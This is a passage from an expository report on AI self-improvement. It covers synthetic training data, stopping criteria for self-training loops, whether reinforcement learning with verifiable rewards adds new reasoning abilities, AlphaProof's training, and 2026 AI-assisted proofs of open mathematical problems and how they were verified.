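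The gains are good evidence that a model can get more out of a fixed set of documents, with some qualifications. The comparison leaves out the computation spent writing the synthetic text. In predicting unseen web text, the trillion-token models gained only 17% and 29% of what more real text would have given them. The method also had a little outside help, since it used an existing Qwen model to find related documents, according to the slides from Yang's (2026) thesis defense. The experiment ran only one round, so it doesn't show whether a second would help.

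The slides sum up the case for such text as "Human data is better, but AI data is infinite." Its usefulness was limited, however. Yang chose how much synthetic text to use by testing different mixtures, and the larger model benefited from more of it.

Rewriting existing text is a simpler method. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports gains of 4.7 to 5.2 points from adding rewritten web pages. Textbook-like formats worked better than plain paraphrases. For most kinds of rewriting, using a generator with more than a billion weights helped very little further. The original pages were still essential for common sense and variety of language.

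*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a model that improved by 16.6% after training on its own paraphrases together with real text. Paraphrases from a weak one-billion-parameter model helped little, but beyond a certain point, stronger generators brought no further improvement. The paper therefore describes paraphrasing more as a way to present the same data differently than as self-improvement.

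### When a closed loop has nothing left to learn

A loop that runs for many rounds needs some sign of when to stop. Wang and colleagues propose one called learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's problems and answers. They then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text:

C_t = ℓ(D_t) − ℓ(D_{t−1})

Here D_t is the text from round t, and ℓ is the small model's average prediction error per token after training on D_{t−1}. If the small model fits the earlier round perfectly, C_t equals the divergence between the two rounds' distributions plus the change in entropy. A C_t near zero means the new round contains little that was not in the previous one.

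Wang and colleagues ran a plain self-training loop for 15 rounds on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. At several points during the loop, they sampled eight solutions to each of 500 test problems.

| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 (C_t reaches zero) | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 (accuracy peaks) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
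| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The data-processing inequality can't explain this decline, since it would allow the model to stay at its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to a process that resembles model collapse: once the data contains nothing new, further training favors solutions that are already likely and suppresses correct but rarer ones. According to the paper's appendix, the plain loop checked answers against the true ones, so it wasn't fully closed. A correct verifier evidently doesn't prevent the narrowing by itself.

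The same rise and fall occurred with five other methods, including STaR, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. In all six runs, C_t fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below that threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% at round 15 and 47.2% for the best round of each run. Stopping when accuracy on a separate set of problems no longer improved gave a slightly higher average, 47.0%, but it requires problems with known answers.

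C_t measures novelty, not truth, so a model that began writing gibberish would get a high score. Unlike epiplexity, C_t does not separate structure from randomness. It also depends on the task staying the same. When a run switched from mathematics to programming, the warning came two rounds after the peak unless the researchers retrained the small model on the new task.

In a final experiment, Wang and colleagues added new problems to a training loop that had stopped improving the model. They took problems from public mathematics collections, choosing those that differed from the previous round's and resembled the ones the model got wrong. The model's average score on seven math tests rose from 53.6% to 55.7%. The model still wrote all the solutions itself, which suggests that new problems can restart learning even without new human solutions.

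## Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

Wang and colleagues' self-training loop lost solutions that the model could once find, even though the verifier was correct. The same may be true of RLVR in general. When RLVR raises a model's exam score, the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. This matters for self-improvement because a loop that only makes existing abilities more reliable will eventually run out of abilities to improve.

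### Many attempts before and after training

Researchers test this by comparing how many problems the base and trained models solve with one attempt per problem, and then with hundreds. If training has added abilities, the trained model should still solve more when both get hundreds of attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually passed them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts.

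Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and followed both measures:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

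On new problems, the first 150 training steps raised the score with one attempt per problem by 15 points and lowered the score with 256 attempts by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised the one-attempt score by 3 points and lowered the 256-attempt score by more than 4.

After training, the models solved few problems that they had not solved before. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

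By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. So the test can detect new abilities when a model has them.

### How the average rises while coverage falls

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 2% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Training then raises its success rate on A to 80% and lowers its success rate on B to 0%.

| | Before training | After training |
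|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 2% | 80% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 1.5% | 40% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better when only one answer is needed, but the base model overtakes it at 48 attempts, because by then it has probably solved A and has a fair chance of having solved B.

Training can do this without ever penalizing a correct answer to B. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 28% for A and 15% for B. The model will therefore probably learn from a success on A sooner, and each success it learns from makes another more likely. Because the same weights produce both answers, learning to solve A can make the model less likely to use the rare method that solves B.

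Cautious sampling does not fully explain this loss of variety. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured the entropy of individual tokens and of final answers. Entropy is higher when the possibilities are more evenly spread. In one model, training raised token entropy from 0.44 to 0.52 but lowered answer entropy from 1.30 to 0.66, meaning the model became less predictable from word to word but settled on fewer answers.

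### Sharpening and its limit

In the theory of sharpening that Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, the number of samples needed to make a model's best responses more likely depends on how likely those responses already were.

The objective that Wu and colleagues give for RLVR shows what ideal sharpening would do. Training maximizes

E[R − (1/β) log(π(y|x)/q(y|x))]

where q(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives response y to problem x, π(y|x) is the trained model's probability, and R is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. The second term penalizes moving away from the base model, and a larger β weakens the penalty. The best possible π is proportional to q(y|x)e^(βR), so every correct response gains by the same factor relative to every wrong one:

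odds of success after training = e^β × odds before training

Raising the success rate on problem A from 2% to 80% multiplies its odds by 196, from 1:49 to 4:1. The same factor would raise problem B from 1% to 66%, so perfect sharpening would have helped with both problems. The loss of B comes from training on limited samples with shared weights. But a problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts would still be solved only about once in 5,000, and one with no chance of success would stay at zero.

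Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so its chance of producing a correct solution is never exactly zero. In practice, training has to come across a success, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If a problem has a one-in-a-million success rate, only about one in every 62,500 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. Until one does, the model can get better at that problem only through what it learns from other problems.

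AlphaGo Zero did not run into this limit, although it started from random play. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to the enormous number of possible texts. A language model needs pretraining to produce any plausible attempts that could earn a reward. Pretraining also keeps the model close to what it already does, because attempts very different from its usual output are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

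Evidence from the weights fits this account. Ye and colleagues repeatedly discarded all but the largest component of the weight change during training, and accuracy on test problems barely fell. They take this as a sign that RLVR mainly changes which answers a model selects. This evidence is indirect because a simple change to the weights could still have large effects.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts a correct final answer however the model reached it. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model could benefit more from lucky guesses than a trained model if its answers are more varied.

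In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. They compared a base model with 32 billion weights to a version trained with RLVR, and had a smaller reasoning model check each trace several times. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual when given enough attempts. With the reasoning checked, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended.

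They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and p the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average GRPO weight approaches

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, training favors sound reasoning on average. The proof covers only the training problems, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always be larger. In their own training run, the model came to answer most of the easier questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

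Luck can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test. They also read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time:

| Problems | Base model: solved with at least one sound solution | Trained model: solved with at least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
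| AIME 2024, without easily guessed problems | 5 of 6 (one more was unclear) | 4 of 6 |

These are small samples from 7-billion-parameter models. Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions but relied on an 8-billion-parameter judge model, and at 1,024 attempts per problem even a rare mistake by the judge can change the result. Their finding also depends on the benchmark. On two easier sets, the base model needed only a few attempts to reach sound solutions, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Lucky guesses probably account for much of the base model's apparent advantage on hard exams with short answers, but little of it elsewhere.

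### Longer training

Another objection is that most of these training runs were short and covered one subject. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model learned to solve 29 word problems that the base model's most probable answer had got wrong, though the base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts. But a further 2,000 steps of training past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when correct answers in the wrong format were counted. The paper describes this as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

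Nvidia's Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL) is the best-known attempt to go further. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the company, describes the recipe. Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The main danger was entropy collapse, in which the model commits to a narrow set of outputs early and stops exploring. Sampling at a higher temperature only delayed it. Three measures helped more:

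- Nvidia let training raise a token's probability by up to 40% before the limit on updates took effect, while keeping the limit for lowering it at 20%. This gives unlikely tokens more room to grow.
- It kept GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy, but made it small.
- When progress stalled, it replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model and restarted the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

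Accuracy on a single attempt rose by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, because the original model kept putting its answers in the wrong kind of tag.

Wu and colleagues ran the large-k test on ProRL's models, with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The table shows how many problems the later version and its starting model solved at least once.

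| | Both | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other tasks | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |
| Total | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |

The trained model lost almost four problems for each one it gained. Chance alone would produce some gains and losses, since a model can easily miss a problem that it solves once in several thousand attempts, but the two numbers should then be about equal.

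The totals combine tasks with very different results. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, an early version of ProRL's model solved 96% in one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the early version solved more than the starting model in one attempt (28% against 4%) but less within 1,024 (30% against 40%). On three other kinds of puzzle, it still solved more at the largest number of attempts tested. Long training can therefore extend what a model solves, most often on tasks outside mathematics. A likely reason is that the starting model had already been trained heavily on mathematics, which left less to add.

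Further training does not reliably help. In another run that Wu and colleagues followed, the trained model had gained the ability to solve 13 olympiad problems by step 30 but lost the ability to solve 22. By step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's progress stalled after thousands of steps and that the model sometimes got worse. The company then had the model make more attempts at each problem during training. Yue and colleagues also found that going from 8 to 32 attempts per problem improved their trained model's pass@128, though the base model still did better.

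### Combining old skills

A model could also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) studied this with artificial arithmetic problems that a model can solve by working forward from the start or backward from the result. The researchers first taught models to solve problems of two to five steps. Reinforcement learning then extended this skill to harder problems of six to nine steps, so it added to what the models could do.

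However, reinforcement learning did not teach models a strategy they lacked. Models that had learned only forward or only backward reasoning improved on problems that suited their strategy but hardly at all on others, and leveled off at about 60% and 50%, respectively. A model that had seen both strategies did better because reinforcement learning could teach it which one to use.

Sometimes a model has the necessary skills but fails to put them together. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), models solved more problems at a given number of attempts when the prompt split each problem into simpler questions. The method needs no stronger teacher:

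1. One copy of the model learns to write the simpler questions. It earns a reward if they lead to at least one correct solution.
2. A second copy practices on the original problems. When it mostly fails at one, it tries again with the simpler questions as hints.
3. Training then teaches it to give the successful solutions without the hints.

The hints turn some all-failed groups into groups with a success to learn from. The method still requires problems with known answers.

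### Problems just out of reach

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, June 2026), which trained five models with 7 or 8 billion weights in three rounds. Each round began with 256 attempts at every training problem, repeated three times, to find the problems at the edge of the model's ability. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these, and the model learned to imitate them. The model then underwent reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen to include some it could already solve.

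On three exam sets, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. The starting models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting each model separately. The trained models solved 226 of these and failed 38 that the starting models had solved, a ratio of about six gains to one loss. ProRL's model lost almost four problems for each one it gained.

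There are three reasons for caution. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row probably has a success rate below 1.2%, but not necessarily zero, so it may already have been able to solve some of the 226 problems occasionally. The training also used the teacher's solutions, so it was partly distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to add abilities. Cai and colleagues did not test a model that was given the solutions without reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much each step contributed.

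The third reason is that one starting score looks too low. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the AIME 2024 problems at one attempt and only 17% within 256, even though Wen and colleagues had used the same model to judge AIME solutions. Something in the test setup, perhaps a limit on answer length, probably held it back, and training may have adapted it to that setup. This doubt applies less to the Qwen2.5 models' gains.

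### Rare abilities and repeated rounds

These results show that ordinary RLVR on a fixed set of problems mostly makes the base model's existing abilities more reliable, and often causes the model to lose some of them. The models tested had up to 32 billion weights, which is small by current standards. There were exceptions, mainly when training was long and varied, when the starting model was weak at the task, or when hints or a teacher made the first successes possible.

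The large-k test cannot sharply distinguish a new ability from a very rare one. The distinction doesn't matter much to users either, because an ability that appears once in a million attempts is of little use, particularly if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. Training that makes such an ability dependable is therefore valuable.

Making a model more reliable at short steps can also give it a new ability on long tasks. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a 20-step task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it will complete the task 82% of the time. By the strict definition the model has learned nothing new, but it can now usually finish a task that it almost never finished before.

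Repeated rounds of training may raise success rates further than a single round. In the sharpening formula, a round that multiplies the odds of success by 196 raises a one-in-a-million success rate to 0.02%. If developers then make the trained model the new reference, as Nvidia did at each reset, a second round raises the rate to 3.7% and a third to 88%. This assumes that every round produces enough successes to learn from, which is hardest in the first round.

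*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses one training run to help the next find successful attempts. The second run starts again from the base model. In one of every 16 attempts, the model from the first run replaces the new model's choices when it considers them very unlikely to work. Accuracy improved, but the paper doesn't report how many problems the model could solve if given many attempts at each.

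Cai and colleagues' count of training problems that stayed unsolved after 256 attempts is more direct evidence about repeated rounds:

| Model | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 49 | 46 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 113 | 41 | 43 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 71 | 58 | 48 |

Only Qwen3-8B kept clearly improving after the first round. All three rounds used the same pool of 1,948 problems, so the experiment does not show what would happen if each round added new problems.

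## Reasoning that exceeds human work, and its use as training data

Most of the training experiments described so far used small models and problems with known answers, but larger systems have now settled open problems. Each case raises two questions: whether the system produced reasoning that no person had produced, and whether training on such reasoning improved a model. For AlphaGo Zero, the answer to both is yes, but only in Go. In mathematics, AlphaProof provides the best evidence on the second question, while the open problems that general models solved in 2026 are mostly relevant to the first.

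### AlphaProof: learning from its own proofs

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind turned theorem proving into a one-player game. A position is an unfinished proof in Lean, with the facts the prover may assume and the goals that remain. A move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof by one logical step. A network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof needs, and a tree search like AlphaZero's tries the suggested tactics in Lean.

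Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proofs, and the score then counts only the part with the longest proof. If one part takes 3 more tactics and the other takes 7, the position scores −7. The search prioritizes the part that looks hardest, since proving the easy part is useless if the hard one can't be proved.

AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements to prove because mathematics, unlike chess, has no single starting position that leads to all of it. People had written far fewer of these statements in Lean than in ordinary language, so DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems into Lean. DeepMind generated several translations of each problem and repeated the process as the translator improved, which produced about 80 million formal statements.

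The translator learned partly through a loop like STaR's. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. The model then wrote reasoning and a translation for problems for which DeepMind already had a correct formal version, and AlphaProof tried to prove that the translation was equivalent to that version. When it succeeded, DeepMind added the reasoning to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples. The translator's first attempt was still right on only 60% of a sample of 50 olympiad problems.

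Wrong translations did little harm, because AlphaProof did not need an answer key. The system chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement. Suppose a problem is to prove that n + 1 ≤ 2n for every positive whole number n, and the translation leaves out "positive". The new statement is false, because n = 0 gives 1 ≤ 0. Disproving it is still valid practice.

The main training loop had three steps:

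1. A program picked a statement, favoring those that AlphaProof had not tried or had solved only some of the time. It allowed a longer search after each failure.
2. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof, and Lean checked every step.
3. The network trained on the successful proofs and disproofs, mixed with some human proof steps. Failed attempts played no part in the updates.

| Material | Amount | Who produced it |
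|---|---|---|
| Public code and mathematical text for pretraining | 300 billion tokens, used about 50 times | Mostly people |
| Proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics | 300,000 | People |
| Problems in Lean, translated by hand | 3,500 | People |
| Problems in Lean, translated automatically | 80 million | A Gemini model |
| Proofs and disproofs from the main loop | 90% of each training batch | AlphaProof |

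Learning to imitate the human proof steps took about 10 days on one of Google's specialized chips. The main loop took about 80,000 chip-days and the translation about 100,000, so supplying the problems took more computation than learning to solve them.

### What the training achieved

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 189 from the Putnam competition. DeepMind had filtered the translated training set to remove material too similar to these problems.

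| Computation per problem | Method | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system in the comparison solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. AlphaProof's results varied widely by subject. At the largest compute budget, it solved about three-quarters of the IMO problems in number theory and algebra, but only a fifth of those in combinatorics.

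Training also reduced the amount of search AlphaProof needed. The final version solved about 30% of the IMO problems with 300 simulations each, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search. Yue and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary RLVR, where the untrained model caught up when it had enough attempts. AlphaProof's training therefore seems to have added abilities. AlphaProof had far more problems to learn from, and its search could find proofs that the network alone would probably have missed.

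The last two rows of the table come from a second stage of training, on variants of a single hard problem. A Gemini model wrote the variants, using 791 pairs of problems and variants as examples. A variant might be a special case, a generalization, an analogous problem or a step that a proof could use. The model wrote more variants from the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until each hard problem had hundreds of thousands of them. A copy of AlphaProof then trained on the variants and the original problem together.

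This stage was essential at the 2024 IMO. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Some required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini guessed 500 answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong ones. For two of the problems, it eliminated 98% to 99% of them within ten minutes per guess. After two to three days of training per problem, AlphaProof proved three of the five, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together, the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

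AlphaProof's proofs are therefore a clear example of sense (b), data that trains a better model. The main training loop started from a network that had learned from human proofs, and training mainly on AlphaProof's own proofs made it much stronger. No experiment compared these proofs with an equal number of human ones, because people have not written that many. That shortage was the practical reason for generating the proofs, and it makes them an example of sense (a) as well.

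The case for sense (c), new reasoning that people can check, is weaker. Many of the 80 million statements had presumably never been proved, but only because nobody had written them down. The competition problems all had human solutions. Hubert and colleagues point out that such problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematicians also have to invent new ones.

### Navier–Stokes

Until recently, AI's contributions to open problems were modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a November 2025 paper that tested the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system improved slightly on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians involved, thought an expert could have found any one of these improvements with a few months' work.

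On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its system had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, do not always remain smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling this question. According to the proof, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can speed up without limit in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite.

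OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff directed the work:

1. They gave groups of AI agents different versions of the problem, asking some for a proof that solutions stay smooth and others for a disproof.
2. They also set easier problems. About 100 agents spent 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and proved that these can blow up even with no outside force.
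3. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler proof in their prompts.
4. They used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to other groups.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof after 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem and 300 billion across all the problems they tried. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. OpenAI's estimate is several million dollars.

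OpenAI's account mentions no mathematical step supplied by staff, but the agents built on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a solution from an infinite series of layers. The mathematician Tao (2026) explains that each new layer is a small, rapidly varying correction, which the slower motion already present amplifies until it dominates, just in time for the next layer. Each layer needs only a smooth outside force, but the combined force of all the layers was not smooth, and making it smooth was the remaining task.

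Lean checks only the formal proof. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, summarizes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen find that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem is proved in any case. But if a developer trained a model on the written proof, the Lean check would not show whether the written steps were valid.

### The dispute over the method

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced related results with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth external force. They used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, and had a version verified in Lean by August 22. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had access to this work.

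OpenAI says it started its project after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the prize problems, but that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair published it. It says its proofs are substantially different, and it recognizes the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. It considers it unlikely that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it "cannot rule out" the possibility.

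Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that researchers worry about whether they can safely use a laboratory's tools on unpublished work. The dispute also affects how much of the result counts as machine reasoning. If the model had learned part of the method from the two mathematicians' sessions, its agents would have needed to discover less themselves. The final proof would still be new, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof of an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

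In November, again with a lot of help from AI, the pair went further than OpenAI and proved that Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up without any outside force.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known set of trivial ones, lie on a single line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, an Anthropic staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. It failed, but it raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), names the model as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification, and credits a person, Jarred Sumner, with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

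Alpöge released a full proof on November 20, again produced with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the accompanying four-page note, which dates the work from October 6 to November 16. Alpöge, a mathematician, guided the search closely. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered it from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together.

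The argument is based on Stepanov's method, which proves a similar theorem about curves over finite number systems. It uses polynomials with repeated zeros at the same point, which have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another.

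The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

- Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined carefully.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
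- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The first and third checks address the usual weak point of formal proofs, which is that the statement proved may differ from what people meant. Here the statement is short and existed before the proof, so people could read it even though they could not read the proof.

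Alpöge writes in his note that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude also drafted a prose version, but he did not publish it because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages a day, a mathematician would need 68 years to read it. The argument is an example of sense (d), reasoning that people can neither produce nor check unaided.

### Other open problems

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero, and the all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Researchers had long assumed that the time needed must grow essentially as n² for the first and n³ for the second. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic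 model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM reduces the time by about 1% at best, but many other results relied on the two assumptions.

In November, OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. One is an algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution under linear constraints. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm needs grows only moderately with the size of the problem and does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof passed verification in the proof checker Lean.

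The amount of human guidance varied widely. According to Quanta Magazine, which Torres cites, Alpöge's work with Claude was long and expert-guided, while most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted on November 12 that nobody had yet run the strictest comparison tests on many of the 377.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by the pseudonymous LessWrong author djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI's progress therefore doesn't come mainly from counterexamples, which are often easy to check once a search has found them.

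### Which results people can check

The cases fall among the four senses as follows:

| Case | Grounds for trusting the reasoning | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's new Go strategies | People can play them out | (c) |
| AlphaProof's training proofs | Lean | (a) and (b) |
| AlphaEvolve's 23 improvements | Comparison with the best known results | (c) |
| Claude's bound on zeta zeros | A written proof that two mathematicians studied | (c) |
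| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution | Lean, with a separate written proof | (c) |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | A written proof that two experts reworked | (c) |
| Linear programming and polynomial Hirsch | Lean, for the Hirsch disproof | Probably (c) |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean alone | (d) for now |

The line between (c) and (d) can move as people study a proof. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three results released on November 20 by how well people have digested them. The proof of blowup for the Euler equations without an outside force is readable. The corresponding Navier–Stokes paper is technically readable but needs proper rewriting, and the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis exists only in Lean. Alpöge expects others to simplify the Lean proof massively.

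Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have already unpacked an AI proof of a related result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. This form requires only that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie.

AI can also help people check human work. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a different proof, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Torres notes that within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

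### Whether the new proofs have trained later models

During the Navier–Stokes project, the agents had the AI-generated Euler proof in their prompts, and it helped them produce another proof. But a prompt does not change a model's weights. The internal model was still in training, and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version partway through. OpenAI does not say in its account whether the agents' proofs or messages were used in that training, so this case doesn't show whether reasoning that exceeds human work is useful as training data.

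Any developer could train on the Riemann proof, since Alpöge published the code. The proof's 819,000 theorems and lemmas far outnumber the 300,000 human proof steps AlphaProof started from. But they may be poor examples to imitate. If the argument can be shortened as much as Alpöge expects, a model that copied its style would learn to write proofs much longer than necessary, whereas AlphaProof's reward favored short ones.

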